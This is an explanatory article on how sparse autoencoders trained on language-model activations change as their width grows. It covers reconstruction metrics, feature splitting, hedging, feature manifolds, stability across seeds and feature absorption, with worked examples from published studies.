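# How Feature Quality Changes as Sparse Autoencoders Get Wider

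## What a sparse autoencoder is and how different widths are compared

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of another network, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that a person can interpret. The number of parts is the SAE's width. Researchers choose it before training, and published SAEs range from about two thousand parts to tens of millions. A wider SAE takes more compute to train and reconstructs the original activity more accurately. It is harder to establish whether its individual parts are also better, because different measures of quality do not all change in the same direction as width grows.

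### Activations, latents and sparsity

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, this vector has 768 entries. Most work on sparse autoencoder width uses vectors from the residual stream, the running sum that each layer reads from and adds its output to.

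Single entries of an activation vector seldom correspond to anything a person could name. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory. In its basic model, an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A space of 768 dimensions can have at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are more features than that, some directions overlap, and a readout of one feature picks up a little of the others. This interference is rare and small when few features are present at a time. An SAE estimates the feature directions. Training produces many more directions than the vector has entries, and a handful of them, each scaled, should add up to any given activation.

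The equations are short. For an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries and a dictionary of $n$ latents,

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder, on the left, turns $x$ into $n$ non-negative numbers, nearly all of them zero. The decoder, on the right, turns them back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of $x$. Each of the $n$ positions is a latent. A latent has its own row of encoder weights, which determines when and how strongly it fires, and its own column of decoder weights, a direction that it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its strength. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses "latent" for these learned units and "feature" for whatever the language model itself represents, while earlier papers used "feature" for both. The distinction is useful when comparing widths because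 $n$ counts only latents, and a concept that a person can label, such as "text in French", may have one latent, several or none.

The average number of latents active on a token is called L0. An SAE with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 32 describes each token with about a thousandth of its dictionary. The function $\sigma$ and the training loss together keep L0 low, and three designs are common:

- A ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty sets negative values to zero and adds to the reconstruction loss a charge, weighted by a coefficient $\lambda$, on the sum of all latent activations.
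- A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latent values on each token and sets the rest to zero.
- A JumpReLU SAE sets to zero any latent whose value falls below a learned threshold, one per latent, and its loss charges directly for the number of active latents.

The choice of design affects how cleanly researchers can compare widths. With TopK they set L0 in advance, since it equals $k$, but with the other two designs L0 depends indirectly on $\lambda$ and they learn its value only after training. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) compared designs across widths at an L0 of 128 and had to interpolate between runs for every design except TopK. The L1 penalty also shrinks all activations toward zero, including those that should be large.

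### Two ways to measure reconstruction

The simpler measure is the normalised reconstruction error,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation vector. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means that the SAE does no better than guessing the average every time. Some papers call the same quantity the fraction of variance unexplained.

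This error treats all parts of the vector alike, whether or not the language model uses them. Loss recovered measures the damage to the model's own predictions. The researcher runs the language model, swaps the activation at one layer for the SAE's reconstruction, lets the remaining layers run as usual, and records the cross-entropy loss on the next token (lower is better). Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark of eight SAE measures, define the score as

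$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ the loss when the researcher replaces the activation with zeros. Suppose the untouched model has a loss of 3, zeroing raises it to 13, and the reconstruction gives 3.5. The score is then $(3.5-13)/(3-13) = 0.95$.

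Zeroing the residual stream damages a language model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE for GPT-4, which has 16 million latents, has a loss recovered of 98.2%. But GPT-4 with that reconstruction in place predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. A gain of one percentage point near the top of the scale, say from a narrow SAE to a wide one, can therefore correspond to a large change in how well the model works.

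Lieberum and colleagues avoid the baseline and report the plain increase in loss, $H^* - H_{\text{orig}}$. They also found that SAEs on the residual stream raised the loss more than SAEs on the output of a single sub-layer, although the normalised errors were about the same. They conjecture that later layers depend on the residual stream for everything, so a small error there does more harm.

### Why wider SAEs reconstruct better, and why that is not enough

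At a fixed L0, extra width cannot make the best achievable error worse, because a wider dictionary can contain the narrower one plus latents that never activate. In practice, extra width lowers the error because the encoder can choose each token's active latents from a longer list. With $k = 32$, there are about $2^{234}$ ways to choose the active set from 2,048 latents and about $2^{426}$ ways to choose it from 131,072. Both codes have the same L0, but the second can carry more information. Gao and colleagues describe this as a looser information bottleneck and therefore consider it unfair to compare SAEs of different widths by reconstruction error.

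They also measured how fast the gain comes. For TopK SAEs on GPT-4, trained until the error stopped improving, the normalised error followed

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26 \ln k \,-\, 0.017 \ln n \,-\, 0.042 \ln k \,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085 \ln k}.$$

Only the first term depends on the width $n$. At $k=32$ it shrinks roughly as $n^{-0.16}$, so doubling the width reduces it by about 11%, compared with about 14% at $k=128$. The second term is a floor that remains however wide the autoencoder gets, and it is about 0.20 at $k=32$.

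Gao and colleagues note that the error floor is a little odd, because an arbitrarily large SAE can reconstruct anything. They suspect that activations contain a component with little or no structure, and that extra width helps very little in reconstructing it. In a test on pure random noise with 768 dimensions, the error fell with an exponent of only −0.04, against about −0.26 on real activations from GPT-2 small. So the formula is best treated as a summary of the widths they could train. It also breaks down when $k$ approaches the number of dimensions, where reconstruction becomes trivial.

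An SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly without learning useful features. An SAE with infinitely many latents could do so with only one active latent per token, the sparsest possible code, if its decoder directions filled the space so densely that every possible activation had a latent pointing almost exactly at it. But each latent would then represent a particular activation instead of a feature that many activations share. Two French sentences would activate unrelated latents, and nothing in the dictionary would show that they share a language. Gao and colleagues call such an SAE "completely structure-less and uninteresting", and Karvonen and colleagues give the same case as a reason to look beyond the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

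No real SAE is near that limit, but the same difficulty exists at ordinary widths because extra latents can lower the error in more than one way. Some may pick up concepts that the narrower SAE missed, while others may divide a concept it already had into more specific pieces, which is called feature splitting. Researchers have therefore devised tests of the latents themselves, such as whether one latent can classify a labelled concept, whether a written description of a latent predicts when it fires, and how the model's output changes when a latent is set to zero. However, Shi and colleagues warn that an SAE can score well on such tests while splitting one feature of the network across several latents.

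### The three sets of SAEs behind most of the evidence

Training many SAEs that differ only in width takes a lot of compute, and most of what researchers know about the effect of width comes from three collections. OpenAI's grid comes from the paper by Gao and colleagues. The SAEBench suite has over 200 SAEs and was built for the benchmark of the same name. Gemma Scope, a public release from Google DeepMind, has SAEs for every layer of two open models and, for a few layers, a "width series" of up to about a million latents.

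| | OpenAI grid (Gao and colleagues) | SAEBench suite (Karvonen and colleagues) | Gemma Scope width series (Lieberum and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model and layer | GPT-2 small, layer 8 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12; Pythia-160M, layer 8 | Gemma 2 2B, layers 5, 12 and 19; Gemma 2 9B, layers 9, 20 and 31 |
| SAE design | TopK | Seven designs | JumpReLU |
| Widths | Include 2,048, 32,768 and 131,072 | 4k, 16k and 65k | 16k to 1M |
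| Sparsity | $k$ up to 512 | L0 targets of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640 | Several L0 values at each width |
| Training tokens | Grow roughly as $n^{0.6}$ to reach convergence | 500 million at every width | 4 billion at 16k, 16 billion at 1M, 8 billion between |

The OpenAI team chose a layer near the end of GPT-2 small because they expected it to hold many features without yet being specialised for predicting the next token. The grid varies $n$ and $k$ independently, so widths can be compared at a fixed sparsity. At the edge of the grid, where $k=512$ is not far below the 768 dimensions of the vector, many latents fire on a large share of tokens and the trends seen at smaller $k$ break.

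In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues held more constant by training every SAE on the same data in the same order, so that width, design and L0 are the only intended differences. Besides ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU, the suite includes four other designs: Gated, P-anneal, BatchTopK (which sets the number of active latents over a whole batch of tokens) and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries). Designs that control sparsity through a penalty did not always reach their L0 targets, so two SAEs with the same target may differ somewhat in sparsity.

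Gemma Scope reaches much greater widths, on larger models, but only layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model have all seven widths from $2^{14}$ to $2^{20}$. The other layers in the series have three: 16k, 65k and 1M for the 2B model, and 16k, 131k and 1M for the 9B model.

In all of these collections, the number of training tokens per latent falls as width grows, so width is not the only thing that changes. SAEBench trains each SAE on 500 million tokens, which is about 122,000 per latent at width 4k and 7,600 at 65k. Gemma Scope uses four times as much data for its widest SAEs as for its narrowest, but they are 64 times as wide, so tokens per latent still fall by a factor of 16, from roughly 244,000 to 15,000. OpenAI trains its SAEs to convergence, but the widest still get fewer tokens per latent. A lower score at large width may therefore partly reflect undertrained latents.

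The nominal width can also overstate how many latents are in use. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, they found that up to 90% of latents were dead, and they cite an earlier SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. They largely fixed the problem by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a second loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. In their 16-million-latent SAE, 7% of latents were dead.

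### Shapes of the curves, and a disagreement

Some scores, most clearly loss recovered, improve steadily as width increases. Others worsen steadily, which is called inverse scaling. Karvonen and colleagues found inverse scaling in most designs for feature absorption, where a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one has taken over. A score may also peak at a middle width, in which case a study with only two or three widths will show a gain or a loss depending on where they fall. The direction of the curve can depend on the layer or on L0, which an average will hide. SAEBench's main plot of width against quality averages all SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200, and a separate plot shows the change from 16k to 65k by sparsity.

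Quality can also stop improving as SAEs get wider. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared several existing SAE designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Between 16k and 524k latents, these SAEs largely stopped improving on two tests, one of concept detection and one of selective editing. The paper's new method, which replaces the encoder with a step-by-step search for the best latents, kept improving over the same range. The paper is recent and the comparison comes from the method's inventors, but if the result holds up, the plateau is partly due to how people train SAEs and is not a fixed property of width.

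The two main studies of width reached different conclusions. In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported that their measures of latent quality "all generally improve with autoencoder size". A year later, Karvonen and colleagues called the scaling behaviour "mixed" in SAEBench. Their wider SAEs had better reconstruction and better descriptions of latents, but separated concepts less well in most designs. The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. SAEBench found decline on tests of absorption and of removing one concept from a classifier while leaving another intact, and the OpenAI team ran neither test. The teams also used different language models, and one trained its SAEs to convergence while the other trained for a fixed number of tokens. Because of these differences, comparing the two findings cannot show how much of the disagreement is about width.

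## What the added latents do: new, split and mixed concepts

Researchers compare the individual latents of a narrow SAE with those of a wider one trained on the same activations to see what the extra latents represent, since a score for the whole SAE does not show this. The wider SAE can pick up concepts the narrow one missed and split concepts it already had. It can also have room for separate latents for two concepts that a single latent mixed in the narrow SAE.

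Splitting is the hardest of these changes to judge. A wider SAE might replace a latent for weekdays with a separate latent for each day, and whether that is an improvement depends on what the researcher wants to find.

### Telling new latents from split ones

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used a method they call stitching to separate new latents from split ones. They trained eight SAEs with an L1 penalty on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths doubling from 768 to 98,304 latents. L0 stayed between 35 and 44. Mean squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, and most of the drop came at the smaller widths. The first doubling reduced the error by 0.50 and the last by 0.07.

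Stitching works because an SAE's reconstruction is the sum of a constant bias and one contribution from each active latent. A researcher can therefore add the contribution of one latent from the wide SAE to the narrow SAE's reconstruction without changing anything else. The error falls if the narrow SAE had missed that latent's concept, and rises if the narrow SAE already represented it, because the reconstruction then includes it twice.

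It would take too long to test every combination of latents this way, so the team looked for a cheap way to predict the result. They used the cosine similarity between decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For each latent in the wide SAE, they found its highest similarity to any latent in the narrow SAE. An earlier post by two of the team, Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives the counts for adding each of 1,536 latents, one at a time, to the 768-latent SAE:

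| Highest similarity to any latent in the narrow SAE | Adding the latent lowers the error | Adding the latent raises the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less ("novel") | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 ("reconstruction") | 281 | 598 |

Low similarity is a strong sign that a latent adds information, since 96% of the novel latents lowered the error. High similarity is a weaker sign that a latent adds none, because about a third of the reconstruction latents also lowered the error. Bussmann and Leask call the 0.7 cut-off somewhat arbitrary. By these counts, 43% of the wider SAE's latents are novel, but the share is about 35% in the post's summary, so both figures are approximate.

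One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure". The most similar latent in the narrow SAE, with a similarity of only 0.35, fires on words like "suggest" and "note". When the "make sure" latent is active, the narrow SAE's error is 0.59 higher than when it is inactive, while the wider SAE's error is only 0.29 higher, as expected if the narrow SAE could not represent the phrase.

Adding all 657 novel latents at once reduced the narrow SAE's error by almost 10%, roughly half of the gap between the two SAEs. It also raised L0 from 35 to 53, because the stitched SAE can activate the new latents as well as all the old ones.

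The reconstruction latents mostly affect sparsity. The researchers linked every latent in the wide SAE to the latents it resembled in the narrow one, then swapped each linked group as a whole. Most swaps raised the error slightly, but nearly all of them lowered L0. By adding the novel latents and then swapping the groups, the researchers could move from 768 latents to 12,288 through a series of intermediate SAEs.

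Weekdays are a clear case of splitting. The 768-latent SAE has one latent for days of the week, while the 49,152-latent SAE has latents for single days and a few that cover several days. According to Bussmann and Leask, the direction of the smaller SAE's weekday latent is close to the average of the single-day directions.

Bussmann and Leask tried to estimate how much of a wide SAE is new information. They started with the 768-latent SAE and worked up through the wider ones, adding only latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent already collected. After they retrained the decoder, the resulting 40,214 latents reconstructed activations better than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. This suggests that much of the largest dictionary consists of sparser versions of concepts it already contains. But the collection also had a much higher L0, and any SAE reconstructs better when more of its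 latents are active, so the comparison does not give a reliable estimate of the share of new information.

Stitching also worked on two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, but the best cut-off there was 0.4. A latent with a similarity of 0.5 would count as new in GPT-2 and as old in Gemma. The change in error is good evidence that new latents exist, but any count of them depends on the cut-off.

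### Latents composed of other latents

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the narrow SAE at once. Leask and colleagues concluded that wide SAEs combine concepts as well as split them, since a latent that split off from one general concept should resemble only the latent for that concept.

Training rewards sparsity, so a wide SAE may learn latents for combinations of concepts even when the concepts are independent. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can give each colour and each shape its own latent, and a blue square then activates two of them. An SAE with nine latents can have one for every combination of colour and shape, so a blue square activates only one. The nine-latent SAE is sparser and reconstructs just as well, but it has no latent for "blue".

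To see whether this happens in practice, the team trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the 49,152 latents in a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE reconstructs each direction from a dictionary of 2,304 "meta-latents", using about four at a time. A latent that fires on Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into ones for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

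The descriptions of the meta-latents help identify the latents they compose. Given the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini picked the correct description of the latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest directions from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's performance dropped only a little.

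But the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The rest may include whatever is specific to Einstein, as opposed to German scientists in general. So the experiment shows that latents in a wide SAE share parts and that a narrower SAE finds many of those parts, but not that GPT-2 has no separate representation of Einstein. Leask and colleagues draw the more limited conclusion that no single width gives a dictionary that is both complete and made of indivisible parts, because narrow SAEs miss concepts and wide SAEs contain composite latents.

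### Mixed concepts: feature hedging

When a narrow SAE has no latent for a concept, part of that concept can end up in the latents of related concepts. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this problem feature hedging and studied it in small artificial examples and in language models.

A small calculation shows how it arises. Let feature A be present in 25% of inputs and feature B in 5%, with B appearing only when A does. Their directions $A$ and $B$ are perpendicular and have length 1. The SAE has one latent, which fires with strength 1 whenever A is present. Of the inputs with A, 80% contain A alone and 20% contain both, so the average squared error on those inputs for a decoder direction $d$ is

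$$0.8\,\lVert A-d\rVert^2 + 0.2\,\lVert A+B-d\rVert^2.$$

A weighted sum of squared distances is smallest at the weighted average, which is $d = 0.8A + 0.2(A+B) = A + 0.2B$. With the pure direction $d = A$ the error is 0.20, and with the mixed direction it is $0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.64 = 0.16$. The training loss is therefore lower with an impure latent. When A appears without B, the reconstruction contains a little B that was not in the input. Deleting the latent to remove A also removes some of B.

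A stronger sparsity penalty does not help here. The mixed latent fires on exactly the same inputs as the pure one would, so L0 is the same for both.

The calculation holds the latent's strength at 1. In a real SAE, the encoder can mix in B, which makes the latent fire more strongly when both features are present. If the encoder and decoder use the same direction, the best mixture has about 0.24 parts of B to one part of A. Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on data with these probabilities. In both the encoder and the decoder, the latent's similarity to B was about a quarter of its similarity to A.

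Hedging does not require that B appear only with A. The SAE's constant bias can take over the share of B that is present whether or not A is. What remains for the latent is the difference between how often B appears with A and how often it appears without A. Chanin and colleagues tested several cases:

- When the two features were independent, the difference was zero. The latent was clean, and the bias contained 0.2 of B.
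- When B appeared in 20% of inputs with A and in 10% of those without, the latent contained some of B. A strong L1 penalty removed the mixture, because mixing B into the encoder makes the latent respond to B alone, which costs sparsity.
- When B appeared in 10% of inputs with A and in 20% of those without, the latent contained a negative amount of B. No L1 penalty removed it.

With a second latent, the SAE learned both features correctly in the two correlated cases. When one feature appears only with the other, a second latent leads to a different problem, feature absorption.

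Language models have no known list of true features to check against, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging by adding latents to an SAE and seeing how the old ones changed. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, made two copies, added 64 new latents to one, and trained both for another 250 million tokens. If an old latent had contained part of a concept that now has its own latent, that part should leave the old latent. The "hedging degree" is the average difference between the two copies' old decoder directions, measured along the directions of the new latents, minus the difference expected along 64 random directions.

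The researchers measured the hedging degree on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at widths from 128 to 65,536. It was much higher at widths up to 4,096 than at larger ones, and it never reached zero. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than SAEs with an L1 penalty, which fits the second case in the list above. The method understates total hedging because it only measures what 64 new latents pull out. Adding 64 latents enlarges a 128-latent SAE by 50%, but the widest SAE by only about 0.1%. In a test at width 8,192, the hedging degree kept rising until the researchers had added about 250 latents.

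In one case, adding a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 produced a latent that fired on references to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new direction tracked the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use mainly for linking style sheets. The attribute is more general than style sheets, and the old latent seems to have represented part of the more specific concept before the addition.

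The reasoning about hedging also applies to splitting. The narrow SAE's weekday latent is close to the average of the single-day latents, as expected if one latent had to cover seven directions. Comparing decoder directions cannot settle whether GPT-2 has a general weekday feature. If it does, the narrow SAE found it and the wide one split it. If GPT-2 represents only the seven days, the weekday latent was a mixture that the wide SAE corrected.

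### Continuous features that take up many latents

The concepts discussed so far each have one direction and are either present or absent. Some features of a language model may instead have more than one dimension and vary continuously. Researchers call these feature manifolds, and the simplest example is a circle. The days of the week may be an example. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-2's activations for the names of the days formed a cycle.

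Adding latents can keep reducing the training loss on such a feature long after the SAE can reconstruct it. Suppose the activations lie on a circle of radius 1. Four latents, pointing in the positive and negative directions of each axis, can reconstruct every point exactly. But a point halfway between two axes needs two latents active at about 0.71 each, for a total activation of 1.41, and the L1 penalty is proportional to this total. Adding a latent in exactly that direction reduces the total to 1. Each further latent on the circle lowers the penalty for points in a small arc around it.

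Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs on a circle and found that the loss could keep falling until the SAE had dozens of latents. In their model of training, latents go wherever they reduce the total loss most, and frequent features count for more. Latents can therefore go to a common manifold, where each one still reduces the loss slightly, instead of representing rare features. They simulated the case in which the most common feature is such a manifold and every other feature needs exactly one latent. When the gains from adding latents to the manifold declined slowly, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

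That simulation shows what could go wrong, but the paper gives good reasons to doubt that it happens in practice. The circle in the experiment has a fixed radius, whereas a real feature is probably stronger on some inputs than on others. When the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped benefiting from more latents after about two per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Michaud and colleagues consider this probably the strongest argument against their own concern.

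They also looked for crowding in real SAEs. If thousands of latents covered one small manifold, their decoder directions would be almost identical to their neighbours'. In the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had a neighbour that close. Some of those SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents whose similarity to their nearest neighbour was above 0.97. In an SAE with 262,000 latents, every one of these neighbours was dead. Many of the live latents in these pairs fired on single digits or letters, which the researchers could not explain. An SAE trained on an image model did have a substantial fraction of near-identical latents, but these could be plain duplicates.

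Michaud and colleagues leave the question open. Manifolds are a plausible reason for some splitting, but there is little sign that they take up most of the dictionary at Gemma Scope's widths.

### Do wider SAEs find the same latents twice?

If an SAE recovered the features of a language model, training it again from a different random starting point should give the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They matched each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity, once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions. They call a latent shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7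 each time.

When Paulo and Belrose varied only the width of SAEs trained on Pythia, the fraction of latents shared between two seeds fell as the SAEs got wider. For TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on a sub-layer of Pythia-160M, 42% of latents were shared. The figure was 30% for an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, though that is also a much larger model. Some unshared latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases and had a good written description, but the SAE from the other seed had no similar latent. Across nine seeds, about 35% of latents appeared in only one SAE.

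Leask and colleagues found far more agreement in their GPT-2 SAEs. Between two SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart with a decoder similarity above 0.7. Their test was easier to pass because it ignored the encoder, but the design of the SAEs probably explains more of the difference. Leask and colleagues used an L1 penalty, and Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with L1 than with TopK.

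Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, dispute the pessimistic reading of such results. They measured the average similarity of paired decoder directions, with no threshold, and reached about 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M. The shared fraction could still be well below 80%, since an average of 0.80 can include many poor matches. They had also tuned the settings of each SAE design to maximize this score. Latents that fired less than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of only 0.51, against 0.96 for the most frequent ones. A wider SAE has more rare latents, so its average repeatability should fall even if its common latents are as stable as before.

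Part of the decline also comes from training data. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased the overlap, and they trained every SAE in their width comparison on the same 8 billion tokens, so the wider ones had fewer tokens per latent. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, so an SAE can reconstruct well long before its individual latents have settled.

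Unstable latents may matter less than one would expect from their number. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents which change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction. These latents also tend to lie together in small subspaces that recur between seeds. If so, two SAEs can cover the same subspace but divide it among their latents differently, for example by placing them at different points around the same circle.

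### Why a middle width can be best

Song and colleagues trained SAEs with too many and too few latents on artificial data whose true features were known. With 160 latents for 80 features, the latents matched the true features well, with an average similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between two training runs was only 0.77. The SAE had twice as many latents as it needed, so it could represent a feature in several equally good ways, and each run learned a different one. With 80 latents for 800 features, the similarity was 0.75 to the true features and 0.60 between runs. In a smaller test with 16 latents for 16 features, the similarity to the true features was about 0.97, and the similarity between runs was about the same.

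In such a setting, the best width equals the number of features. Below that width, latents mix concepts that lack a latent of their own. Above it, learning new concepts can no longer reduce the loss, so the remaining latents represent finer pieces of concepts, composites and duplicates. A measure that is lowered by both problems will rise with width and then fall.

No one knows how many features a language model has, and their frequencies differ enormously. Song and colleagues imitated this variation by giving groups of features very unequal frequencies. The SAE assigned more than a proportional share of its latents to the common groups and too few to the rare groups. The same SAE can therefore be too wide for common concepts and too narrow for rare ones. With 16,000 latents, it might split weekdays into separate days while still mixing an obscure programming term into the latent for a more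 common one. Widening it would give the obscure term its own latent but worsen the splitting of the weekdays.

The best width depends on which concepts a test uses and which faults a measure is sensitive to. A test built on common, general concepts, such as parts of speech, should favour a narrower SAE than a test built on rare and specific ones. Reconstruction error does not penalise splitting, so it keeps improving with width. A measure that needs one latent to cover a whole concept is worsened by both splitting and hedging, so it may peak at an intermediate width. Chanin and colleagues point out that using a narrower SAE does not solve absorption, because it has more hedging. Nested training is one attempt to avoid choosing between the two faults. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to train SAEs of several widths and pick the one that works best for their task.

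## Feature absorption: why general latents develop gaps

A wide SAE often has a latent that seems to represent a general concept but does not fire on some examples of it. Feature absorption is one cause of these gaps. On those examples, a more specific latent supplies the general concept's direction, so the general latent does not need to fire. For instance, a latent for "starts with S" may fire on most S words but not on "short", because the latent for the word "short" also supplies the information about its first letter.

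The gaps are easy to miss because researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly, and these don't include the examples it skips. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the problem, proposed a cause and built the first metric for it. They treat absorption as a harmful kind of splitting. When a "starts with L" latent splits into one for capital L and one for lowercase l, a researcher can find both and combine them. With absorption, the missing cases are scattered over latents for individual words, and a researcher can't tell from the general latent which cases are missing.

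### The latent that skips "short"

The clearest example comes from a Gemma Scope SAE on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, with 16k latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 appears to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of tokens the latent fires on that start with S) and recall (the share of S tokens on which it fires), so it is high only when both are high.

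The latent for words starting with S does not fire on "short", although the activation vector encodes the word's first letter. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activation vectors, classifies "short" as an S word, and Gemma can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", fires instead.

To find out which latent supplies the letter, Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma a few worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by the word being tested, so that the correct next token was its first letter. Their measure was the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25, where a logit is the raw score a language model assigns to a possible next token. They then set one latent at a time to zero at the word's position and recorded how far this measure fell. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back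 in so that nothing else about the activation changed.

Removing latent 1085 lowered the score by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. Because the latent's direction also represents the rest of the word, the researchers tested whether the letter part caused this effect. They subtracted the direction's component along the "starts with S" probe and repeated the test. The large effect disappeared, so the letter part was responsible.

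The cosine similarity between latent 1085's decoder direction and the probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the S direction to the reconstruction as latent 6510 would have.

### Why a gap lowers the training loss

Adding a second latent to the hedging example shows why training produces such gaps. A now stands for "starts with S" and B for "short". They are the same perpendicular pair as before. A is present in 25% of inputs and B in 5%, always together with A. The SAE has two latents, each with a decoder direction of length 1.

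The SAE can give features A and B a latent each. Both latents then fire with strength 1 on an input with both features. Alternatively, the second latent's decoder can point halfway between A and B. That latent then reproduces $A + B$ by itself, firing with strength $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, and the first latent does not fire.

| Input | Share of inputs | Separate latents (strength of each) | Absorption (strength of each) |
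|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 20% | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| A and B | 5% | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Neither | 75% | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Average number of active latents | | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average total activation | | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Reconstruction is perfect in both cases, but absorption is sparser. The L1 penalty falls from 2 to 1.41 on inputs with B. The average number of active latents, which JumpReLU SAEs penalize, falls from 0.30 to 0.25 per input. In a TopK SAE, absorption frees one of the $k$ places for another latent, which can then reduce the reconstruction error. However, the A latent's recall falls to 80%. Its precision is still 100%, so the inputs it fires on don't reveal the gap.

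The L1 saving can be larger in a real SAE than in this example. Suppose the letter contributes a length of 1 to the activation for "short" and everything else about the word is perpendicular to it. A cosine of 0.12 implies the rest has a length of about 8.3. Separate latents would have a total activation of 9.3, while one combined latent would have an activation of $\sqrt{8.3^2 + 1}$, or about 8.3. Combining them therefore avoids nearly all of the L1 penalty for firing the letter latent.

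Chanin and colleagues prove the general point by describing a continuous path from no absorption to full absorption. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 marks the position on the path:

$$\text{encoder: } A - \delta B,\; B \qquad\qquad \text{decoder: } A,\; B + \delta A.$$

When both features are present, the first latent fires at $1-\delta$ and the second at 1. The reconstruction is $(1-\delta)A + B + \delta A = A + B$, which is exact for every $\delta$. If $p_{AB}$ is the probability of both features and $p_A$ that of A alone, the average L1 cost is

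$$p_{AB}(2-\delta) + p_A.$$

The sparsity loss falls steadily as $\delta$ grows, provided that B sometimes occurs. Any pressure toward sparsity therefore favours more absorption, and the reconstruction loss does not counteract it. The proof does not fix the length of the decoder directions. If the length is set to 1, the total activation on an input with both features is $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which also falls steadily, from 2 at $\delta=0$ to 1.41 at $\delta=1$.

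The proof covers only this one path, so it doesn't show whether training follows it. To check, the researchers trained an SAE with four latents on artificial data made of four perpendicular features, one present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. When the features occurred independently, each got its own clean latent. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the latents for those two showed full absorption, while the other two latents stayed clean.

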